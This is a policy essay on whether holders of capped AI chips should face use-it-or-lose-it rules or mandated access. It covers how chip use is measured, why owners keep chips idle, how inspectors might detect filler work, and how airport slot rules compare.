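# Use-it-or-lose-it rules and mandated access for holders of capped AI compute

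## Chip caps, existing holders and the two kinds of rule

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the very large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Frontier developers need hundreds of thousands of these chips, only a few factories can make them, and inspectors can count them, so several proposals for slowing AI development start with the chips. One of the simplest is a production cap, a legal limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may make in a given period.

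A production cap leaves existing chips with their current holders. Firms that bought chips or signed long rental contracts early would then hold compute that newcomers could not easily buy. Regulators of airports, mobile-phone networks and gas pipelines have faced similar problems and tried two remedies. Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, a holder who leaves capacity unused loses the right to it, temporarily or permanently. Under mandated access, the holder must serve others on regulated terms, even if all its capacity is in use.

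Slowing AI down became a mainstream position in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Agreeing on a method is harder, and a chip cap is only one of those proposed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles.

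### Caps on production, on stock and on use

The number of AI chips in the world at the end of a year is the number at the start, plus the year's output, minus the chips that fail or are scrapped. A production cap limits only the output. A stock cap limits how much hardware a firm or country may hold in total, and a use cap limits how much computing it may do with that hardware.

Most of the treaty proposals lean towards regulating the stock of chips and their use. In the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, countries would move their existing chips into declared centres, where inspectors could monitor the work or verify that the machines were off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also covers ways to locate and monitor existing chips. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree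 to delay superintelligence until 2040, has auditors in the data centres and chip factories. According to the essay *Introducing Plan A*, each side could then be confident of seeing at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips. Limits on output are only a marginal part of the plan, which might add tradable quotas for consumer chips if production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

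Use-it-or-lose-it rules make most sense alongside a cap that limits chip production but not chip use. Where a cap requires chips to be switched off and inspectors check that they are, it would be absurd to punish the owners for leaving them idle.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe how production quotas might work in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Authorities would first define a "high-performance" chip by its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark. Chip-producing countries or blocs (they name the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) would then allocate quotas to their own manufacturers, under an international agreement or an alliance of producers. A manufacturer would need a licence to produce above a set threshold and would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. If it exceeded its quota, it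 could be fined, lose its licence or be blacklisted and cut off from chipmaking tools. They base this on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for controlled substances according to projected legitimate use, and the oil producers' group OPEC.

Governments could also revise the quotas as risks, demand and existing stockpiles changed. The stockpile adjustment is mentioned only briefly, but presumably a larger stockpile would justify a smaller quota. The chips that incumbents already held would then reduce the number of new chips that anyone else could buy, so a provision meant to control the world total would strengthen the early buyers.

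Al Ramiah and colleagues propose several ways to control who uses chips that have already been made. Cloud companies would check the identity and purpose of large customers. Firmware updates could give a chip a fixed budget of calculations, after which its operator would have to apply for a new licence. A registry would follow each chip from owner to owner. They do not propose a duty to use, lease or share idle chips. Their closest proposal is to impose penalties and extra scrutiny on buyers of exported chips for "excessive stockpiling", but it makes no provision for passing the surplus to anyone else.

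Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier considered a plain annual limit on output, which they call a "compute quota", and were not enthusiastic. It would probably raise prices, which would most hurt users who already struggle to pay. It would also discourage investment in factories that governments might later want, and it would not help a government choose who gets chips, except by pricing some buyers out. As an alternative, they describe a "compute reserve", in which a public body would buy most or all leading-edge chips at market value, then resell them or lease time on them at whatever rate seemed safe. Such a reserve could favour newcomers if its managers wished. But it would not affect access to existing compute, as Sastry and colleagues note, so early holders would keep what they had.

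### Why a cap makes old chips more valuable

Suppose the world has 1,000 identical chips, and factories can supply more at a cost of $2 per hour of use. Nobody will pay much more than $2 an hour to rent an old chip, because a new one costs the same. At that price users want 2,000 chips in total, so the factories make another 1,000.

Now a law limits new output to 200 chips. There are 1,200 chips for 2,000 would-be uses, so the rental price rises until 800 of those uses drop out, say at $5 per chip per hour. Old chips rent at the higher price too. Someone who rents out 500 chips bought before the law changed collects an extra $3 per chip per hour, or about $13 million over a year of continuous use.

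That extra $3 is scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists only because supply is limited. Grandfathering means letting existing holders keep what they have when a limit takes effect. A production cap does this by default because it doesn't restrict chips that have already been made. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage over newcomers that comes from holding the scarce asset.

Scarcity rent need not lead to entrenchment. If an owner's own project earns $4 an hour from a chip and a newcomer will pay $5, the owner does better to lease the chip, and the newcomer can enter the market. The early buyer is richer but no safer from competition. Entrenchment requires a further obstacle, such as a newcomer with a good idea who can't raise the money, or an owner who keeps the chip idle because it expects to lose more from a strong rival than it would earn in rent (strategic withholding). The case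 for either remedy rests mostly on how common such situations would be. The windfall alone is a weaker argument, because a tax could capture it with much less administration.

Something like the $5 price already exists without a legal cap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become the tightest constraint on the growth of computing capacity. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, rented for more in 2026 than several years earlier, although computing normally gets cheaper as better hardware arrives. Nvidia's six-year-old A100 chips are also still in commercial use, according to a company statement relayed by the law firm Pinsent Masons, though Nvidia has an interest in buyers believing that its products hold their value.

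In an ordinary shortage, high prices pay for new factories, and CNAS expects supply to respond over several years. A legal cap blocks that response, so the rent would last until the law ended or the old chips wore out or fell too far behind the few new ones.

### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

The firms that build the leading models often do not own the chips they use. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity available to five leading developers. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, which compare the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second with the number for an Nvidia H100.

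| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | SpaceX |

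Cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other firm, and around half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business. Meta owned about 2.3 million, of which perhaps half ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that Meta held roughly a tenth of the world total. At that ratio, the 6.1 million or so that the five developers together used would be about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The margins of error are wide, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the split inside Google and Meta is partly guesswork. Still, a rule aimed at "the AI labs" would miss most of the chips, and one aimed at owners would first affect cloud companies that already rent to any customer.

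The effect of a cap would depend heavily on when it started. About three-quarters of the compute that the five developers had at the end of 2025 had arrived within the previous twelve months, so a cap would also hurt the leaders, who have relied on new deliveries. A firm that looks like an incumbent in one year's figures may have been a middling customer the year before. Anthropic and SpaceXAI had about the same amount of compute at the end of 2024, but a year later Anthropic had nearly twice as much.

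Rivals also lease to each other already. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. It agreed to rent Google another 110,000 GPUs from October for $920 million a month, and signed a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI. Given Epoch AI's estimate of those chips' capacity, Google's price comes to about $4.50 per H100 equivalent per hour. That is roughly three times the $1.30 to $1.60 in a survey of multi-year contracts in August 2025, though the terms surely differ.

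These deals are evidence that an AI developer will sometimes supply a competitor, but weaker evidence that one would do so under a cap. SpaceX was still expanding Colossus 2 when it signed them, so it could expect to replace the compute it rented out, which it could not do under a cap. Two of its three tenants were also among the richest buyers in the market.

### The two remedies and the choices inside them

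A use-it-or-lose-it rule ends or suspends a holder's right when use falls below a set level. For chips, the mildest version is probably a forced lease, in which the owner keeps title and a third party gets the machine for a fixed term. The rule is appealing if much hardware sits idle while startups go without, as TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* claims, though any such figure depends on what counts as idle. In principle the holder loses little, since the rule takes only what the holder was not using.

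Unlike a use-it-or-lose-it rule, mandated access applies even when all the holder's chips are busy. This makes it much harsher under a production cap, because the holder then loses every hour it gives a rival and has little chance to add machines. A pipeline company that must carry a rival's gas, by contrast, can sometimes lay more pipe. The advantage of mandated access is that the holder cannot escape it by looking busy.

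No known law applies a use-it-or-lose-it rule to AI chips, and neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Sastry and colleagues develop one, though some national computing programmes may attach similar access conditions. The closest approach to mandated access is a suggestion by Sastry and colleagues that governments might reserve some fraction of existing computing capacity, at subsidised prices, for AI work in the Global South. They give it one sentence and a footnote on the difficulty of ensuring that the intended people benefit. A white paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) covers government acquisition of GPUs, where the state is the recipient. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), the GAIN AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make chip companies meet a certification requirement before they could get a licence to sell advanced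 chips to "countries of concern". The requirement would apply to new sales, not to chips already installed.

Anyone drafting either rule would have to settle at least six things.

| Choice | Use-it-or-lose-it rule | Mandated access |
|---|---|---|
| Test | How much use is enough, and in what unit: chips switched on, hours booked or calculations done | Which holders matter enough to owe a duty |
| Period | The weeks or months over which the regulator averages use | How long a customer may stay |
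| Excuses | Repairs, late installation, a reserve for peaks | The holder's own needs, security, a customer who cannot pay |
| Penalty | Loss of title, a forced lease or a fine | An order to supply, with fines for refusal |
| Recipient | The highest bidder, newcomers only or a public pool | Direct rivals only, or anyone who asks |
| Price | What the holder receives and what the new user pays | The regulated rental |

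The lease price determines who gets the scarcity rent. In the example above, a forced lease at $5 an hour leaves all of the rent with the holder, and the newcomer gains only an assured supply. At $2, the newcomer gets the rent and could make $3 an hour by subletting the chip. A low price therefore requires a ban on subletting and someone to enforce it.

It matters which excuses for idle chips a use-it-or-lose-it rule accepts. Epoch AI estimates that about three in ten of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were not yet running, because of the ordinary delay between sale and installation. A test that counted every purchased chip from the day of sale would classify a growing company as a hoarder.

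The test also has to specify who counts as the holder. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic rents it. If half the racks sat idle, SpaceX could answer that it had leased out every chip, while Anthropic would have only a contract to lose, since it doesn't own the chips. A regulator that checked only ownership and leases would find nothing wrong. To find the idle machines, it would need Anthropic's hourly usage records.

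## How idle chips are measured and why holders keep them

Hourly usage records would show whether a chip is idle only if the law specified which measure of use to apply. A data centre can record at least four kinds of use, and the same machine can appear nearly fully used by one measure and mostly idle by another.

### Four measures of use

The crudest measure of use is whether a chip is installed and powered. By this measure, a chip in a powered rack is 100 percent used even if it never runs any work, and only chips that are not running, such as those still in crates, count as zero.

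Allocation is the share of time for which the operator has assigned a chip to a job or customer. Cloud companies sell allocated hours, and by this measure a data centre leased entirely to tenants is full even if they leave the chips idle.

Busy time is the share of time a chip spends running any calculation. Monitoring software usually labels it "GPU utilisation". It can overstate how much of the chip is in use, because a chip counts as busy even when only a small part of it is active.

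The strictest measure compares the arithmetic a chip does with the most it could do in theory. For example, an operator might allocate a powered chip for 90 percent of the month. If the chip is busy for 60 percent of those hours and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed while busy, it does 21.6 percent of its theoretical maximum (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4).

| Measure | Score | With an 80% threshold | With a 50% threshold |
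|---|---|---|---|
| Installed and powered | 100% | Passes | Passes |
| Allocated | 90% | Passes | Passes |
| Busy | 54% | Fails | Passes |
| Share of peak arithmetic | 21.6% | Fails | Fails |

Whether the owner keeps the chip therefore depends on which definition the rule uses. Epoch AI estimates that three in ten of Google's chips were still awaiting installation at the end of 2025. If the same were true of this owner, the score for its whole fleet would fall to about 15 percent.

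A threshold based on peak arithmetic would penalise some sensible uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that utilisation in this sense ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. Chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, especially when they generate text for users. A company running a chatbot could therefore fail a test that a company training a model would pass, even if both used their chips as efficiently as current methods allow.

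The measure also has two versions. Model FLOP utilisation counts each necessary operation once (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts repeats. Repeats are usually legitimate, because programmers often make a chip recalculate an earlier result during training when fetching it from memory would take longer. But a rule that counted repeats would reward an owner for adding more, and to exclude them the regulator would need to know what the chip was calculating and why.

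Busy time is probably the least bad choice for a legal test. Owners already record it, and it treats training and chat services more or less alike, but it is very easy to fake.

### What the 2026 surveys covered

The lowest figure in circulation for GPU utilisation is 5 percent. Cast AI, which sells software for automating cloud and AI workloads, calculated this average across 23,000 clusters managed with Kubernetes, a program that spreads work across many machines. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* describes the clusters as enterprise servers. The TechRadar headline about 95 percent of enterprise GPUs is probably based on the same figure.

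Cast AI profits when companies worry about waste, though that does not make its figure of 5 percent average utilisation wrong. The bigger problem is that the figure may not show how much capacity is idle. If the average gives a little-used cluster of ten chips the same weight as a busy cluster of a thousand, it could be far below the utilisation of all the chips together. The figure also means that chips are idle 95 percent of the time only if Cast AI measured busy time, because a chip can work all day and still do 5 percent of its theoretical arithmetic.

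Some figures for idle time come from surveys rather than meters. In September 2026, 81 percent of enterprises running AI in production said that their GPUs sat idle at least half the time, compared with 80 percent in August, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026). The respondents worked at organisations with 100 or more employees, or advised them as consultants. Across the July, August and September surveys, which had 385 respondents in total, the figure was 79 percent, according to *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

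The answers are steady from month to month, which is some evidence that they aren't random. But they are estimates by people who may never have looked at a usage log. They also measure the share of firms, not chips, so most of the hardware would be busy if the fifth of firms with busy machines owned most of it.

In the pooled survey, 70 percent of respondents whose GPUs were idle at least half the time planned to adopt, expand or replace an AI platform within a year. Of those, 90 percent were looking at public clouds and companies that sell access to models, and only 8 percent at enlarging their own private clusters. 机器之心's explanation is that firms reserved chips in a panic during the shortage, and then their staff preferred the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run on the developers' servers and not on the firms' own chips.

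Neither source has much information about frontier developers. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechNewsWorld that few companies could justify buying so many GPUs unless they were a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company), a neocloud (a specialist in renting out GPUs) or an AI startup. Those exceptions are the firms that matter most under a chip cap. Idle enterprise chips also might not be much use to a newcomer who wanted to train a large model, which takes thousands of chips with fast links between them. Forty spare GPUs at an insurance company would be too few for that, though they could run a small model for customers.

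For the biggest holders the public evidence is mostly news reports, which are better at showing why chips stand idle than how many do.

### Chips without electricity

In 2026, Amazon put Nvidia GB300 server racks in warehouses because some of its American sites had too little power to turn them on. Its cloud division, AWS, expected to receive about $5 billion worth of the racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that, according to internal emails obtained by Business Insider and summarised in TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing the racks.

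AWS used to take ownership of racks only when they reached the data centre. According to SecurityDog (2026), in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*, it now takes ownership and pays earlier because the scarce hardware might otherwise go to someone else. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks near their destination normal practice and denied that the company lacked a workable plan for installing them. The emails give the value of the racks arriving but not of those waiting, so the size of the stockpile is unknown.

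High prices have not ended this kind of idleness. In mid-October an index of rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chip stood at $6.01 an hour, about 40 percent above its January low, according to 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Amazon had a strong incentive to switch its racks on but could not. A forced lease would help only if the new user had a building with spare power and suitable cooling, which few newcomers have.

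Amazon already faces use-it-or-lose-it rules for electricity. An internal AWS dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk" reportedly tracks, among other things, the clauses under which the company could lose its share of grid capacity if a project missed a milestone.

A production cap would probably shrink this problem even without a use rule. Racks pile up when chips arrive faster than builders can connect them. If far fewer new chips arrived each month, builders would catch up within a few years, and power might then be more plentiful than chips.

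### Gaps between training runs, and the resale market

AI developers sign rental contracts that last for years, but they train models in bursts. Between training runs, they may make little use of the servers while still paying for them.

Brokers told The Information that some developers have started renting out surplus servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, December 2026). One of these developers is a well-known startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. A broker expected more firms to lease out their chips between training runs. Anthropic also took over surplus capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought.

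Price partly explains the timing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Faisal writes that rents on some long leases had dropped by 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks, although several published indexes of GPU rents held fairly steady. The indexes draw mostly on neoclouds and so miss much of the market. Some firms may have rented too much compute while others still could not get enough.

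Others have been trying to make such trades easier. A marketplace for used H100s and A100s opened in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). In October, Jasper Zhang, the head of the computing company Hyperbolic, proposed a market in unused GPU reservations. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) reports his reasoning that a company can insure itself against rising rents with a financial contract and still have to pay for machines it no longer needs.

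Voluntary resale achieves much of what a forced lease would. Where rental contracts forbid subletting, a government could release some capacity by overriding those clauses, without testing whether the chips are in use. But the December sales, like SpaceX's leases, are a poor guide to how holders would behave under a cap, because the sellers could expect to rent again later.

### Reserves for busy hours

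Holders keep some chips idle on purpose, to meet peak demand. Suppose a chat service needs 1,000 chips during its four busiest hours each day and 400 during the other twenty. It uses 500 on average, so half its capacity is idle, which would put its owner among VentureBeat's 79 percent. If a regulator took the other 500 chips, the service could meet only half its demand during the busiest hours.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can make demand change much more suddenly. Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps, which also sells software for reducing waste, described a customer whose workload went from zero to 42 processors in less than a minute and then fell idle again. These were ordinary processors, not GPUs, according to Stevens (2026) in *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*. But an owner of GPUs faces the same choice between paying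 for spare capacity and letting some tasks fail.

Others could still use a reserve in the quiet hours if their work could stop immediately, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. This would rule out a training run that needs thousands of chips for two months without interruption.

### Fear of not getting the chips back

Companies also keep idle chips because they doubt they could replace them. Cast AI accepts that this is reasonable when delivery takes a long time and prices are rising. In January 2026, for example, AWS raised the price of reserved blocks of Nvidia's H200 chips by 15 percent. Debo Ray, whose company DevZero works on cloud infrastructure efficiency, gave TechNewsWorld another reason. The team that requests the chips usually isn't the team that pays the bill, so nobody goes back to check whether the request was too large. Ray had seen a cluster with 96 allocated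 GPUs running at 23 percent utilisation.

Even a careful owner might hoard chips. Leasing out one chip for 30 days at $3 an hour brings in $2,160. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the owner then can't get an equivalent chip back in time, and the delay would cost $30,000. The expected loss is $3,000, so the owner does better to leave the chip idle.

A cap would raise the rent, but it would also make a lost chip harder to replace, so this kind of hoarding could get worse. For the same reason, a rule that permanently took idle chips away would give owners a strong motive to make them look busy. A lease with a guaranteed return date would address the fear of losing the chip, and the owner in the example would then take the $2,160.

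### When it pays to withhold chips from a rival

Of the reasons holders keep chips idle, strategic withholding threatens competition most directly. Suppose an AI developer has 10,000 spare chips. Renting them to a rival would earn the developer $50,000 an hour after costs, but the rival could use them to improve its product and take customers, which would cost the developer $80,000 an hour in lost profits. The developer is therefore $30,000 an hour better off leaving the chips idle than renting them to the rival.

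If the rival cannot lease chips elsewhere, the owner is $30,000 an hour worse off leasing its chips than leaving them idle. But if another holder can lease the rival an equivalent block, the owner loses the $80,000 whether or not it leases, so it is better off leasing and collecting the rent.

| Owner's choice | Rival cannot rent elsewhere | Rival can rent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lease the block | −$30,000 an hour | −$30,000 an hour |
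| Leave it idle | $0 | −$80,000 an hour |

The owner usually won't be sure whether the rival can find an equivalent block elsewhere. If *q* is the probability that it can, leaving the chips idle costs the owner $80,000 × *q* on average. Leasing them costs $30,000, so in this example the owner withholds the chips only if it thinks *q* is below 0.375.

The incentive to withhold chips also depends on how many firms would lose business to the rival. If the rival would take its $80,000 equally from three incumbents, the one that leased the chips would earn $50,000 and lose about $27,000. It would still gain overall, while the other two would each lose about $27,000. Withholding therefore requires either one dominant holder or an understanding among several, which competition law would normally forbid. A cloud company with no AI model of its own has even less reason to turn a tenant away, although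 some cloud companies have models or large investments in a developer.

Small customers had many providers to choose from in 2026. In mid-October, 34 providers advertised H100s at a median of $3.53 an hour, and an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Larger customers had a harder time, and their prospects changed from month to month. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a comparison of GPU clouds, reported that supply had "gone to zero". In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that startups that rent chips to run models for other companies were struggling to find enough capacity and starting to buy their own. Yet by the end of that month sellers had unsold servers.

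Elon Musk said in December that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for smaller systems that didn't need such links. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) adds that customers who wanted 1,024 or more GPUs could not find enough even at a premium. Musk's company SpaceX rents out very large clusters, so he has a financial interest in saying that rents are high. If the claims are true, withholding capacity is most likely to work for the large clusters that a serious rival to a frontier developer would need.

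A production cap raises the rent, and at $90,000 an hour the owner in the example would lease to the rival even if the rival had no other source of chips. Owners are also more likely to notice chips left idle through neglect, since leaving 10,000 chips idle forgoes $20,000 an hour at $2 a chip and $50,000 at $5. Idle gaps between training runs should become rarer for the same reason. But a cap also leaves the rival with fewer alternatives, which may make it more valuable to keep chips from them. Fewer chips would probably sit idle overall, with strategic withholding accounting for a larger share of those that did.

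None of the 2026 cases looks like deliberate withholding. Amazon lacked the electricity to run its chips, and the AI developers with surplus chips were trying to rent them out. This is reassuring about the present market, but a cap would create more favorable conditions for withholding.

An owner can also keep chips from a rival without leaving them idle, by giving them to its own researchers for experiments worth, say, $10,000 an hour. That is a poor use of hardware that would rent for $50,000 an hour, but it is better than losing $30,000. The chips would count as busy by every measure of use, so a use-it-or-lose-it rule would not apply to them.

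### Filler work

If the owner has no such experiments, it can cheaply run meaningless calculations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. At an assumed electricity price of $80 per megawatt-hour, running these calculations on the whole block would cost about $800 an hour. A forced lease to the rival at the market rent would cost the owner $30,000. Airlines have similarly flown nearly empty planes to keep their airport slots, at much greater expense.

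Filler work already happens on a small scale. Researchers share the GPUs on the University of Florida's HiPerGator supercomputer. Under UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance*, software automatically cancels a job if GPU utilisation stays at 0 percent for an hour. If a job has several GPUs and one is idle, the software cancels the whole job. The university exempts its L4 GPUs from cancellation for now, and describes its most sought-after chips as too scarce to leave inactive.

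Almost any activity meets this threshold, but some users still ran fake workloads to get round it. The university now suspends their accounts for two weeks and requires their sponsors to take responsibility for preventing a repeat. If they do it again, the university refers students for disciplinary action and permanently bans users from outside the university.

UFIT Research Computing says the policy has nevertheless shortened queues and increased the amount of work done. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because most idle jobs on a shared machine probably result from forgetfulness, as when someone starts an interactive session and leaves it running over lunch.

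The policy is harder on people whose work is naturally uneven. The university advises them to split a job into parts, so that they can release the GPU during the parts that run on ordinary processors. It tells people to use a different service if they want to run a language model for users who arrive at unpredictable times. A national regulator could hardly give that advice to a company whose whole business is serving such users.

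A university also has advantages that a regulator would lack. It owns the machines, can see every job, and already has the next researcher waiting in the queue. If it cancels a job by mistake, the job's owner loses an afternoon, whereas a company that wrongly lost a block of 10,000 chips would go to court.

### How an inspector could detect filler work

Most research on checking what AI chips do is meant to catch states or companies that secretly train forbidden models, but some of it also applies to measuring idle chips.

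One method described by Baker and colleagues compares the time the chips were active with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose 1,000 chips were active for 100 hours, or 100,000 chip-hours. Each can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at peak, and the inspector assumes a competent owner would reach 40 percent of that. The owner declares a training run of 7.2 × 10²² operations. At the assumed rate, the run accounts for 50,000 chip-hours, which leaves half the activity unexplained. The rest may be filler, a secret project or bad programming.

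Baker and colleagues would assume high utilisation, so that a cheat could not hide much secret computing by claiming to be inefficient. A regulator looking for filler would have to accept lower utilisation, or it would wrongly accuse mediocre engineering teams.

They also discuss three ways an owner could exaggerate its declared work, with a countermeasure for each. It could claim to have run the same job many times, so inspectors should look for near-duplicates. It could pad its code with calculations that don't affect the result. To detect this, they suggest using software to examine the code and checking whether the finished model is as good as one trained with that much computing should be. Finally, it could declare a task whose answers it can predict with little computing, without running the model, so inspectors could also ask for the intermediate results.

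Baker and colleagues worry about cheats who claim calculations that never took place. Owners running filler do perform the calculations, so a demand for intermediate results would not expose them. A search for duplicates would still catch an owner who ran one job over and over. Examining the code for padding is the most relevant check, but Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest of the three tricks to counter.

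Power meters and other sensors can also help detect filler work that makes idle chips look busy. Training a model draws power in a characteristic pattern, so an inspector could run the declared program on a small trusted cluster and compare its power pattern with the one measured at the owner's site. A crude loop of multiplications would probably stand out, but an owner that knew about the test could design its filler to imitate real training, or train a real model that nobody wanted.

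Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has had little testing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work to check whether it was genuine. In the regime they consider sufficient, inspectors have a machine switched off if they can't establish what it is doing. That is a sensible way to enforce a limit on computing, but it doesn't help determine whether the owner was using the machine properly.

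Even perfect verification would show only that a company ran the program it declared. The company could still train a hundred slightly different versions of a small model, which would be real training runs but not worth the electricity. Honest researchers do something similar when they test which settings work best, and most of their experiments fail too.

An inspector would therefore have to look for circumstantial evidence, such as activity that rises just before each measuring period ends, jobs whose results nobody opens, internal messages, and accounts from staff willing to talk. Another sign would be the owner dropping certain jobs whenever a paying customer other than its rival wanted the chips. Gathering this evidence would expose much confidential research to the inspector, and the penalty would often depend on judging whether an experiment had been worth running.

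## Losing a right through under-use: airport slots

Coordinators at busy airports have for decades applied a use-it-or-lose-it rule, which the industry calls the 80/20 rule. An airline that operates at least 80 percent of a set of take-off or landing times can keep the same set the next year, and one that falls short loses the whole set. Coordinators count whether a flight took place and mostly don't ask whether it was worth making.

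A slot is permission to use a congested airport's runway, terminal and other facilities on a particular date and at a particular time. ACI (2026), the trade body for airports, counts 214 airports where airlines needed slots in summer 2026, up from about 170 in 2015. These airports handle more than 40 percent of global air traffic. Nearly all of them follow the Worldwide Airport Slot Guidelines, which airlines, airports and coordinators write together. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* (1993) gives similar rules legal force in the European Union, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving.

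### Declared capacity and series of slots

Someone has to decide how many slots an airport has before they can be allocated. Under the EU regulation, governments must ensure that each coordinated airport's capacity is set twice a year, taking account of its facilities, the surrounding airspace and environmental limits. Setting capacity cautiously makes slots scarcer. European airports assume bad weather, while American airports assume good weather and accept longer delays when the weather is bad, according to *Effects of the use-it-or-lose-it rule on airline strategy and climate* (Kösters, Meier and Sieg, 2023). Part of the scarcity is therefore a policy choice, as it would be under a chip cap.

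Airlines can gain lasting rights to a series of slots, which EU law defines as at least five slots at about the same time on the same weekday in one summer or winter season. The worldwide guidelines will raise the minimum to seven for summer seasons from 2027. ACL's *Series of Slots Increasing from 5 to 7 Slots* (2026), guidance from the company that coordinates British airports and several abroad, explains that Britain and the EU will stay at five because their legislation has not changed. Where the new minimum applies, an airline with a five-week holiday service will have to apply for its slots again each year.

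### Counting use over a season

Slot use is measured against the slots an airline holds on a baseline date, which is 31 January for the summer season and 31 August for the winter season. Slots the airline returns before that date do not count against it, but later cancellations do.

At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a single flight still counts as operated if the airline moves it by up to 239 minutes, under the Dutch coordinator ACNL's policy, *Definition of series and determination of historic entitlements* (2026). A bigger change counts as a cancellation.

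Suppose three airlines each hold a Tuesday morning departure slot for all 31 weeks of a summer. Airline A cancels four flights and moves two by five hours. Airline B cancels five flights and also moves two by five hours. Airline C sees in January that it won't need the slots for the first seven weeks, so it returns them and uses the rest.

| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
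| Slots held on 31 January | 31 | 31 | 24 |
| Flights cancelled | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Flights moved by five hours | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flights that count as operated | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Share of slots used | 80.6% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Right for next summer | All 31 weeks | None | 24 weeks |

Airlines B and C operate the same number of qualifying flights, but B loses everything because it kept seven weekly slots that it did not properly use. Missing the threshold by one flight also carries a large penalty. An airline with 24 qualifying flights and one week left can secure 31 slots for the following summer by operating the last flight, so flying an empty plane may well be worthwhile.

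ACNL counts each series separately, so an airline with six daily departures at nearly the same time cannot move flights between series to hide that it needs only five.

Airlines can also ask the coordinator to excuse non-use, but weak demand alone is not an accepted reason under the EU regulation. The accepted reasons are the grounding of an aircraft type, the closure of an airport or airspace, serious disruption at an airport, and action such as a strike that makes the service impossible. They also include financial trouble that has left an EU airline operating on a temporary licence, and some legal disputes over subsidised routes.

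### The pool and the newcomers' half

Coordinators put a lost series of slots into a pool with any new capacity. They must offer half the pool to new entrants first, unless new entrants ask for less than half.

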